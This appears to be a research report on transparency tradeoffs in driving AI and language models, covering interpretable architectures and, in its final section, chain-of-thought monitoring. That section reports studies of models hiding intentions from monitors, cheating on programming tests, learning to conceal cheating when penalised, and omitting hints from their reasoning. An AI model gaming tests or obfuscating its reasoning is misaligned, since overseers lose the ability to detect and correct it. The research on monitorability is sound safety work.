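The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Engineers can write a rule in advance for a rare hazard that is easy to foresee, such as a driver coming the wrong way down a freeway. They can't do that for a hazard nobody has thought of, which a network that has learned general caution may handle better. Which approach prevents more crashes depends on how many rare hazards engineers can foresee.

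Wayve also gives a business reason for its approach, which is that it can enter new cities faster without detailed maps or local rules. It says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities. In the Reuters article, Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at the University of Warwick, agreed that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop and deploy, but he wouldn't call either approach safer.

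### Why they kept some structure

Waymo, GM and Aurora say that readable outputs make a system easier to validate and explain. NVIDIA's second stack provides redundancy. In *Mercedes-Benz*, NVIDIA also presents the "dual-stack" design in the Mercedes CLA as a way to build trust with regulators.

Some of the structure would be useful even if no engineer or regulator inspected it. Waymo uses readable objects and road layouts to run simulations, because simulating how a list of objects moves takes far less computation than generating realistic sensor data for every scene. Reinforcement learning also needs them, since the training software can't penalise a planner for hitting a pedestrian without data on the pedestrian's position. GM uses its readable perception outputs this way, and Waymo uses its own to provide feedback during training.

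These performance benefits make readable outputs more likely to survive competition. But a company could still ship a network without readable outputs, for example by using labels only in training.

The companies' statements also serve their commercial interests. Waymo's warning about black boxes applies most obviously to Tesla, its main US rival. Aurora markets its trucks partly as verifiable, and Wayve's case against maps and local rules supports its plan to license one system to many carmakers. NVIDIA sells the computers that run both of its stacks. Agarwal's comparison makes GM's design look best in almost every respect but contains no test results.

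Statements against a company's own interest deserve more weight. Urmson promotes written rules, but he accepts the "bitter lesson" about hand-engineered systems. Kendall sells an end-to-end system but says that more data alone won't make it safe. Nissan is both a customer of Wayve and an investor in it. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions. Nissan still plans to use the system in its Elgrand people carrier in the year to March 2028.

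### Investment and supply deals

Reuters reported in February 2026 (via Zawya) that Wayve had raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion from investors including Mercedes-Benz, Stellantis, Nissan and Uber. Uber promised more if Wayve reaches milestones, which would bring the round to $1.5 billion and Wayve's total funding to $2.8 billion. Kendall said that Wayve still had most of the $1.05 billion it raised in 2024, so money isn't an immediate constraint.

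Supply agreements followed. Stellantis announced plans in May to add Wayve's software to its own driving platform for hands-free Level 2++ driving. In September, Mercedes signed a definitive production agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Wayve secures Mercedes autonomous driving production deal* (2026), with the first customers due to use the system within two years. *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026) reports that this was Wayve's third production deal for consumer cars in nine months.

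These contracts are better evidence than funding alone, because a carmaker puts its own brand at risk. But Mercedes, Nissan and Stellantis all own part of Wayve, so they benefit if it succeeds. Popa (2026) stresses in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that the Mercedes agreement covers only city and motorway driving assistance. The driver will still have to supervise.

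Mercedes is also a customer of NVIDIA, whose dual-stack system it already uses in the CLA. NVIDIA announced in January that the two companies are working on a new S-Class with the hardware and software for Level 4. Mercedes is therefore buying both a two-stack design and one built around a single network, which looks more like hedging than a judgment about which architecture is better.

Companies with more structured designs, such as Aurora, attract money too. In July, Aurora (2026) reported nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, along with new freight customers. It said its trucks had driven hundreds of thousands of driverless miles without a collision attributed to its system. Its new hardware should cost half as much as the previous version, and it expected production to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October.

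### Which structure has survived

Companies have largely dropped the long chain of small modules from the designs they now promote. They rarely use hand-written logic for the main driving decisions any more, though Mobileye's rule-based policy is a clear exception. Planners such as Waymo's and GM's no longer rely only on a list of objects. Companies still use readable objects and maps as additional outputs, and explicit rules to limit what a learned planner may do. A PwC partner told the Japanese summit that combining rules for safety constraints with end-to-end AI for judgement had become the mainstream approach.

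In 2024, Urmson predicted that any system described as end-to-end either wasn't or wouldn't stay that way in practice, because developers would have to patch its mistakes with code. Wayve's safety map and NVIDIA's second stack loosely fit this prediction. Tesla is the main test, but too little is known about its software to say whether Urmson was right.

Companies' choices partly follow the level of automation. Waymo and Aurora operate without a driver, and both enforce explicit rules on the planned path. In a supervised car, the driver independently checks the system, which reduces the need for another check. That helps explain why carmakers are willing to buy Wayve's system for driver assistance even though they find it hard to inspect.

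But the pattern has exceptions in both directions. Tesla's driverless robotaxis use its end-to-end approach, and Mercedes has a dual-stack system in a car that a driver supervises. The sample is also small. Waymo and Aurora both began when rules and modules were standard, so some of their structure may be left over from that time. GM, Momenta and Wayve plan to use one system across several levels, which could bring checkers into supervised cars only because the driverless versions need them.

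Wayve may provide a clearer test of whether driverless operation depends on explicit rules. Wayve and Uber launched the UK's first supervised autonomous rides in September, according to the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026). If Wayve later removes the supervisors without adding a separate checker, explicit rules will look much less necessary.

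## How much capability do interpretable language models give up?

Driving companies kept some readable outputs but let learned features carry most of the information. Builders of interpretable language models also have to decide how much of the computation must pass through the readable part. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, in which people can read only the last step. This seems to reduce capability only slightly, though nobody has measured the loss directly at the model's full size. OpenAI has built small models that people can read down to single connections, but these take far more computation to train and run. None of these models relies on written reasoning steps, which are a separate kind of transparency.

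### From the concept bottleneck to Steerling-8B

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. The network first estimates how strongly each named concept is present in the input, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. In the simplest version, the answer is a weighted sum of the estimates. Training requires correct labels for both the concepts and the answers.

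Suppose a spam filter has two concepts, "asks for payment" and "known sender", and computes

score = 5 × (asks for payment) − 4 × (known sender)

The filter blocks any message that scores above 1. A message with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 4.1, so the filter blocks it. If a person notices that the sender is known and changes the 0.1 to 1, the score falls to 0.5 and the message gets through. The correction works because the decision depends only on the two estimates. For the same reason, a misspelt bank name can't affect the decision, since neither concept covers it.

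Language needs far more concepts than this, and no fixed list will cover everything. Steerling-8B therefore combines named concepts with two channels for whatever those concepts miss. Like other language models, it processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *transformer*, the standard type of network, turns the text into a *hidden state* of 4,096 numbers at each position. A final layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Most language models write one token at a time, but Steerling is a *diffusion* model that fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens.

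Guide Labs built the readable part in five steps:

1. It extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts, which a language model named. "Risk and Danger" is one of them.
2. A small model then marked which concepts appear in each of about 11 billion passages of training text.
3. Between the transformer and the final layer, the engineers inserted a module that estimates how strongly each labelled concept is present. It does the same for 101,196 *discovered* concepts, which training creates without labels.
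4. The module multiplies each concept's strength by a learned list of numbers for that concept and adds up the results. Whatever part of the hidden state this sum fails to reproduce becomes the *residual*.
5. Training rewards the model for predicting text, detecting the labelled concepts and keeping the discovered ones from duplicating them. It also switches off the residual at random, so that the model learns not to rely on it.

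### How an output score splits up

Let *k* be the total from the labelled concepts, *u* the total from the discovered ones and ε the residual. The hidden state is

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

The final layer has a list of weights *W*ᵧ for each token *y*. It multiplies these by the hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products. The score therefore splits exactly:

score(*y*) = *k*·*W*ᵧ + *u*·*W*ᵧ + ε·*W*ᵧ

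Suppose the hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096. It is (2.5, 1.0), and the weights for the token "loan" are (2, −1).

| Source | Part of the hidden state | Contribution to the score for "loan" |
|---|---|---|
| "Finance" (labelled) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| "Rivers" (labelled) | (0, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| A discovered concept | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| Total | (2.5, 1.0) | 4.0 |

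Removing "Finance" from this sum lowers the score for "loan" from 4.0 to 0.4. An engineer can calculate this change exactly because the final layer only multiplies and adds, whereas the highlighting method for PilotNet involves estimation.

Guide Labs measures how much of a score comes from concepts by comparing the sizes of the three terms. In this example, the terms are 3.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so concepts account for 3.9 of 4.0, or 97.5%. Steerling's average is 87.6%, but that counts discovered concepts as well as labelled ones, so it doesn't show how much of a typical prediction comes from concepts a person could name.

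### What the scaling study measured

To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Guide Labs trained four families of models on the same data. Two families generate one token at a time and two are diffusion models, and one family of each type includes the module. The models have between 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. For each family, the team chose four computing budgets, trained several sizes of model at each, and estimated the lowest loss achievable with each budget.

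*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(*p*), in nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For diffusion models, the team estimated an upper bound on the loss. Loss falls roughly as a power of training computation, and the exponent determines how quickly. The team also fitted a curve with a floor, a minimum loss that more computation cannot reduce.

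| Family | Exponent | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| One token at a time, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 |

Guide Labs' numbers don't establish its conclusion that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset on scaling rather than a growing penalty. When two families of models have different scaling exponents, the gap between their losses changes as they grow. The exponent is −0.060 for the opaque family and −0.070 for the interpretable one, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the interpretable family's loss by about 2.3% relative to the opaque family's. For the diffusion pair, the figure is about 4.5%. If these trends held indefinitely, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the opaque ones.

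The team doesn't claim that they will. It explains that models of every size have the same concept library. In the 10-million-parameter model, the concept module makes up about 89% of all parameters, so the smallest interpretable models perform unusually badly and the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast. The explanation is sensible, but it also means the fits can't show how large the gap is once the concept module's share of the parameters is negligible.

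The comparison also covers a narrower range of computation than the three orders of magnitude the team describes. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The opaque models stop at 10²⁰ and the interpretable ones start at 10¹⁹, so the two families overlap only across a factor of ten.

Training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest budget in the study. The curve with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 nats at that scale, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is good evidence that developers can forecast how an interpretable model will perform before training it. But it is only weak evidence of how much capability interpretability gives up, because there is no opaque model of the same size, trained on the same data, to compare Steerling with.

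Such a twin would be fairly cheap to train. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $320,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

### What a loss gap costs in computation and time

If loss falls as computation to the power −0.06, as in the first row of the table, a developer can close a gap by training with more computation. For an interpretable model whose loss is higher by a fraction *g*, the compute multiplier is

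*m* = (1 + *g*)^(1/0.06)

Because the exponent is small, closing even a small gap takes a large increase in computation. The delay is again *d* × log₂ *m*, where *d* is the doubling time of computation in months. Growth rates differ between developers and may change, so the table shows the delay for two assumed rates.

| Loss gap | Compute multiplier | Delay if computation doubles every 6 months | Delay if it doubles every 12 months |
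|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 3% | 1.6 | 4.3 months | 8.5 months |
| 10% | 4.9 | 14 months | 27 months |

A developer with some other reason to want transparency would probably tolerate a 3% gap, but a 10% gap would leave it more than a year behind.

These figures are probably too low for large models. The simple power law predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling, which was off by 0.47 nats, about four times the error of the curve with a floor. As a model approaches the floor, each further improvement takes more computation. Suppose the floor is 1.86 and the exponent of −0.06 holds at a loss of 2.8. For a larger model with a loss of 2.2, closing a 3% gap then takes 2.7 times the computation instead of 1.6 times, and closing a 10% gap takes about 16 times instead of 4.9 times.

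Steerling's loss was 4.2% (0.11 nats) higher than predicted. By the same conversion, this error corresponds to at least 1.8 times the computation at that family's own exponent of −0.072. It is also larger than the 3% gap in the table. Forecasts this rough can't be used to detect a moderate reduction in capability from interpretability, even if someone had made one for an otherwise identical opaque model.

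### Steerling's benchmark results

Guide Labs also compared Steerling with six open models of similar size by their average scores on seven tests of common sense, knowledge, science and mathematics. It says the other models each used 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
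| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% behind, close to the "within approximately 10%" that its team reports. It is 17% behind the four strongest. It leads the two weakest, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, only because of the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, Steerling averages 61.8, LLaMA2 64.0 and DeepSeek 64.3. Steerling's last stage of training included a lot of mathematics, which probably explains why it leads them only on those two tests.

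These results show that an interpretable model can perform respectably, but we can't calculate a compute multiplier from them. Steerling scored higher than LLaMA2 with less computation, much more likely because of its training data than because its concept module saves computation.

Some of Steerling's weaknesses have nothing to do with interpretability. The team hid too many tokens late in the main training run, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Another 150 billion tokens of training, with a gentler schedule and better data, raised it from 29.8% to 46.4%. A second attempt with the same concept module would probably do better.

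### How much does the concept layer explain?

With the residual included, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so at inference the final layer receives exactly what it would have received without the concept module. Any loss of capability has to come from training, which pushes the hidden state towards a form that concepts can describe. Steerling is therefore closer to UniAD, whose planner can use information that never appears in a readable box, than to the spam filter.

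Guide Labs tested a stricter version without the residual, in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Loss was clearly higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy levelled off at around 31%, against 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the stricter model gained only about half as much over guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual because of this penalty and because it didn't know how the penalty would grow with scale. This small experiment is more relevant than the scaling study for anyone who wants every decision to pass through concepts, though many of those concepts would still have no names.

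Three other limits apply to Steerling as built:

- The concept module explains only the last step. If the model gives bad investment advice, an engineer can see that "Investing and Capital Markets" raised the score of a word, but not why the 32 transformer layers below activated that concept.
- Three quarters of the concepts are discovered ones without labels. The final version uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts for each token.
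- The labels are imperfect. People who saw only the words most associated with a concept found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names at 3.98 out of 5 for fit, above the 3.50 for names that other people had written. That is encouraging, but 34 concepts are a tiny sample of 33,732.

Editing the concepts tests more directly whether they drive the output. The team added a concept's learned direction to the hidden state and had a language model judge whether the resulting text was fluent and expressed the concept. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never activated at any edit strength. Further training on such edits raised the combined score from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, but asking for the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before that training. Concepts influence what Steerling writes, but so far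 editing them gives no more control than prompting.

Guide Labs has reasonable replies to some of these points. Each concept's direction is part of the model's own computation, whereas methods applied after training have to estimate one. People can also inspect discovered concepts by looking at which words they promote, and can edit them. The concepts' share of each prediction grew with computation in both interpretable families, so the residual should matter less in larger models. At 8 billion parameters, though, the share was 87.6%, below the 91.9% the fit had predicted.

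Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect labelled concepts better and separate them more cleanly from discovered ones, while more data brings each concept closer to the meaning of its name. If this continues, larger models of this type will have a more readable last step, contrary to what many people expect. These measures don't cover the layers before that step.

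The module's size may become a problem if the library grows. The module has about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and its share would fall below 1% in a frontier model with the same library. But the team eventually wants millions of concepts. Each labelled concept takes about 8,200 parameters at Steerling's width, so a million would need 8.2 billion, about as many as the whole model has now. The engineers could compress the labelled concepts, as they already do with the discovered ones, but the concepts would then explain somewhat less.

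Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that interpretable models give up little capability, and its headline claims are stronger than its evidence. But it also published the failed masking schedule, the weak early steering and the penalty for removing the residual, so its measurements are more credible than its headline claims.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network readable by forcing most of its weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small models on Python code, and in the sparsest ones only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so training can't easily spread one concept over many neurons or pack many concepts into one.

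The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, software removed as much of the network as possible while keeping performance at a set level, leaving a *circuit*. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, which is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model still does the task with everything else disabled, and disabling the few nodes in a circuit badly harms performance.

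Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Steerling's concept scores couldn't have revealed this flaw, because it lies in how the network computes the signal and not in the last step.

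Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If the computation available for training doubles every six months, sparse models would reach a given capability about 40 to 60 months after ordinary ones. They would also need the extra computation for every answer.

In an appendix, the team attributes much of the problem to hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its block-multiplying units, but only about 60 trillion outside those units. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, so the team thinks such models can never fully catch up with dense ones. Better training methods could narrow the gap,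 since many neurons currently end up doing nothing.

The researchers say their sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and they have little reason to exaggerate the limits of a method they developed. They found that larger sparse models can be both more capable and more readable, but they haven't managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

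Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study ordinary ones rather than replace them. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's output changed too. A developer could do this just for an important behaviour such as deception, which would be much cheaper than making a whole frontier model sparse. But the frontier model would still be opaque, and the developer would have to show that the translation was accurate.

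### Can people understand the individual weights?

Finding small circuits for 20 hand-picked tasks doesn't show that the rest of a sparse model is understandable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled individual weights, set each one to zero in turn, and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule describing those places.

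Each rule was tested by restoring the removed weight only where the rule applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If restoring it only after an opening quotation mark recovers 0.0009 of that, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 0.0001, the rule scores 90%. To pass, a rule had to score at least 75%, apply to no more than half of the text, and keep working on text the language model had never seen.

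| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| A second sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, since the share of weights with reliable descriptions is about six times as high in the sparse story model as in its ordinary counterpart. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had reliable descriptions. Still, at least 85% of all nonzero weights had none, even in tiny models built to be understood. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. These rates are best read as a lower limit on what people could understand, because better descriptions might raise them.

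### The Prototype Transformer

In an ordinary transformer, a mechanism called *attention* lets each token collect information directly from earlier ones. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 channels in each layer. A learned list of numbers, called a *prototype*, controls each channel.

Each token sends information to the channels whose prototypes it resembles most. Each channel keeps a running average that gives older tokens less weight. A later token then reads from the channels whose prototypes match what it needs. Because a channel mixes everything it receives, it tends to specialize in related content during training, and some prototypes come to represent ideas that people can name, such as "woman". Engineers can edit a prototype to change how the model handles that idea. The layers that process each token between these exchanges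 are the same as in an ordinary transformer, so they remain opaque.

The team compared the Prototype Transformer with an ordinary transformer of the same depth and width, trained on the same text. The Prototype Transformer had a *perplexity* of 29.5 and the ordinary one 25.8. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so lower is better. The losses were 3.38 and 3.25 nats, a gap of about 4%. If loss scales with computation to the power −0.06, the Prototype Transformer would need about twice the computation to match the ordinary one, a delay of about six months if computation doubles every six months. This is a rough estimate because the exponent comes from other models.

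Yordanov and colleagues report that the perplexity gap shrank slightly with scale, from 15.0% to 14.3%. The gap hardly changed in nats, and it grew from about 3% to 4% as a share of the loss. So whether the design is catching up depends on the measure, and both models were too small to settle the question.

The Prototype Transformer does worse on longer texts. In the smaller version, increasing the length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens worsened its perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the ordinary model's improved from 62.7 to 61.9. All information from earlier text has to fit through the 32 channels, much as all of a modular planner's information has to fit through its interface. Doubling the model's width lowered its perplexity to 70.2, so wider channels remove much of the problem, but they take more computation.

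The design's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. A language model acting as judge also rated its writing 46 points higher than the ordinary model's, which corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons, so higher loss doesn't always mean worse text, at least at this size.

### Deeper transparency has cost more so far

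| Design | What people can read | Largest version tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | The last step, with many unnamed concepts and a residual | 8 billion parameters | Unknown at full size, since no opaque twin exists |
| The same design without the residual | The last step, entirely through concepts, many of them unnamed | About 1.5 billion parameters | HellaSwag accuracy of 31% instead of 36% |
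| Prototype Transformer | How information moves between tokens in every layer | 12 layers, 512 numbers wide | Loss about 4% higher, or roughly twice the computation |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits throughout the network, for simple tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

The designs that let people read more of the computation seem to give up more capability. The comparison is loose, because the models differ in size, data and purpose, and nobody has tried to optimise the last two designs as thoroughly as ordinary transformers. These designs also cover only part of the field. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretable language models into five kinds, including models built from explicit modules, the kind closest to a driving pipeline.

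A developer could probably accept Steerling's type of transparency, since even a 3% loss gap would delay it by months rather than years. But an opaque transformer would still choose the concepts. Making that transformer readable as well currently takes at least 100 times the computation, and no one has yet done it for a model that could compete commercially.

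## Does reasoning in readable steps cost capability?

Language models offer another kind of transparency that needs no special layers. A model can write out its steps before it answers, and people can read that text even though the network itself stays opaque. Until recently, writing out the steps raised capability. But newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so keeping their reasoning readable may start to reduce capability.

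### Why writing steps down made models better

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do in one pass. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) calls this limit the model's depth and compares written reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result, reads it back as input and continues from there.

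Suppose a problem takes 400 calculations, each depending on the one before, and each layer of a model can do one. A model with 100 layers can't finish in a single pass. If it writes down its result after every 100 calculations, it can finish in four passes with three notes. The notes also serve as working memory, because the model can look back at them.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit of reasoning in written steps in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Google's PaLM model eight solved examples before each school maths problem. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples contained only answers and 56.9% when they included the steps. In a separate test on another model, writing a row of dots before the answer didn't help, and neither did writing the reasoning after the answer. The gain therefore came from the content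 of the steps, not just the extra computation.

Transparency did not reduce capability in this case, though it required generating more text. Developers then used reinforcement learning to teach models to write their own, much longer chains of reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023. Hashim credits the technique with most of the advances in reasoning over the past two years.

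### Text against internal vectors

Writing out reasoning also discards information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds about 65,500. When processing later tokens, the model can look up some of its earlier internal vectors, but each layer can use only what lower layers computed. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, so the text is a narrow interface, much like a driving system's list of boxes.

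Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, feeds the final hidden state directly back in as the next input. They applied it to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared the result with the same model trained to write its steps. The average number of tokens or vectors generated is in brackets.

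| Task | No steps | Written steps | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 16.5% (2) | 42.9% (25) | 34.1% (8) |
| Simple logic puzzles | 93.8% (3) | 98.8% (93) | 99.8% (9) |
| Logic puzzles that require search | 76.7% (8) | 77.5% (49) | 97.0% (14) |

Reasoning in vectors instead of text made the model much more accurate only on the search puzzles. A vector seems able to keep several routes open, while text commits the model to one at a time. On school maths, the model took a third as many steps with vectors but scored almost 9 points lower.

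*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) closed most of that gap by training one network to reason in both text and vectors, while pulling its internal state when reasoning in vectors towards its state when reasoning in text. A model the size of GPT-2 trained this way roughly matched written reasoning on school maths with about a third as many steps. A model of about 1 billion parameters kept only about 90% of the accuracy of written reasoning.

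Training a model to reason in vectors is also awkward. When the reasoning steps are text from a dataset, a chip can process them all in parallel, but it has to compute each vector before starting on the next. This may help explain why text remains the standard method even though it carries less information per step.

A related design, *recurrent depth*, runs some layers several times before the model writes each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind. Repeating the layers more times improved its reasoning scores, up to the point where it used as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. Repeating layers therefore saves memory, but it saves computation only if the model can then write less or be smaller.

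According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses...* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Hashim reports that Pachocki said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Doubling a model's depth still matters. In the 400-calculation example, a model with 200 layers needs one note instead of three, and on a problem with 10,000 calculations it needs 49 instead of 99. Much of the reasoning is still written down, but readers see about half as many intermediate results. There doesn't seem to be a public comparison of Astra with and without the loops, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much capability the loops added.

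### How much models can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

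*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes a test of how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times estimate the difficulty of the problems, not how long the models spent on them, so their ratio can't be compared directly with the change in depth.

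Recurrent depth is only one possible reason for the jump. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model both improve reasoning without written steps. A developer that avoids recurrent depth would therefore still see its models do more unwritten reasoning as they improve.

Models still have to write out their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks, because they can do only a limited amount in one pass. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks they couldn't complete without written reasoning. The models could hide their intentions from a monitor only with substantial help, such as a detailed strategy written by a person or repeated practice against the monitor. But current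 models may no longer need written reasoning for tasks that required it in 2025.

### Does the text show what produced the answer?

Even a long chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

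As with UniAD's missing boxes, information can affect a language model's decision without appearing in the readable output. The test is hard on written reasoning, though, because a model can copy a hinted answer without any intermediate steps. A plan to cheat on a long programming task is harder to carry out without writing it down.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied cheating of that kind in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their model had learned to pass programming tests without properly solving the tasks. A monitor that read only its actions caught 60% of the cheating, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. So the reasoning text can be very useful for detecting cheating even if it doesn't fully explain the model's behavior.

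*Monitorability*, the degree to which an observer can identify properties of a system's behaviour, is therefore a separate measure from faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes three kinds of test for it. An intervention test changes the input and checks whether a monitor can detect the effect on the model's behaviour. A process test checks whether a monitor can tell how the model reached its answer. An outcome-property test checks whether a monitor can identify a property of the result, such as a deliberate flaw in code. The paper found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

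Results from late 2026 are worse. GPT-6 Astra's model card, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. This is strong evidence that the reasoning text became less useful for monitoring, because OpenAI was reporting a weakness in its own product.

A model might also control what it writes. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that more post-training and longer reasoning made them worse. The company's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. The findings may differ because of the models or training methods studied, but together they suggest that we can't rely on control staying poor.

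AISI tested models' control over their reasoning by telling them to leave particular content out of it. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to omit content, the test doesn't show how often a model would do so on its own.

### The price of keeping reasoning readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Preserving readable reasoning has at least two drawbacks.

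One drawback of keeping reasoning readable is that developers have to give up some ways of training the model. Baker and colleagues tried penalising their model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The penalty prevented some cheating, but the model also learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. They concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, even where it would improve behaviour in the short run. Rewarding only the final answer is less likely to teach the model to hide its intentions, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning is accurate. Adding a reward for brevity could also remove steps that a monitor needs.

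Readable reasoning can also require more computation during use. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a developer can replace a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. Capability stays about the same and monitorability improves, but total computation rises. Generating text takes computation roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2,000 tokens per answer, and one with 50 billion needs 10,000 to reach the same accuracy. The smaller model then uses 2.5 times as much computation per answer.

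Developers can also ask a model follow-up questions and give a monitor the reasoning behind its replies, which the paper found improves monitorability. The follow-up questions don't change the original answer, so developers could use the extra computation only for suspicious cases.

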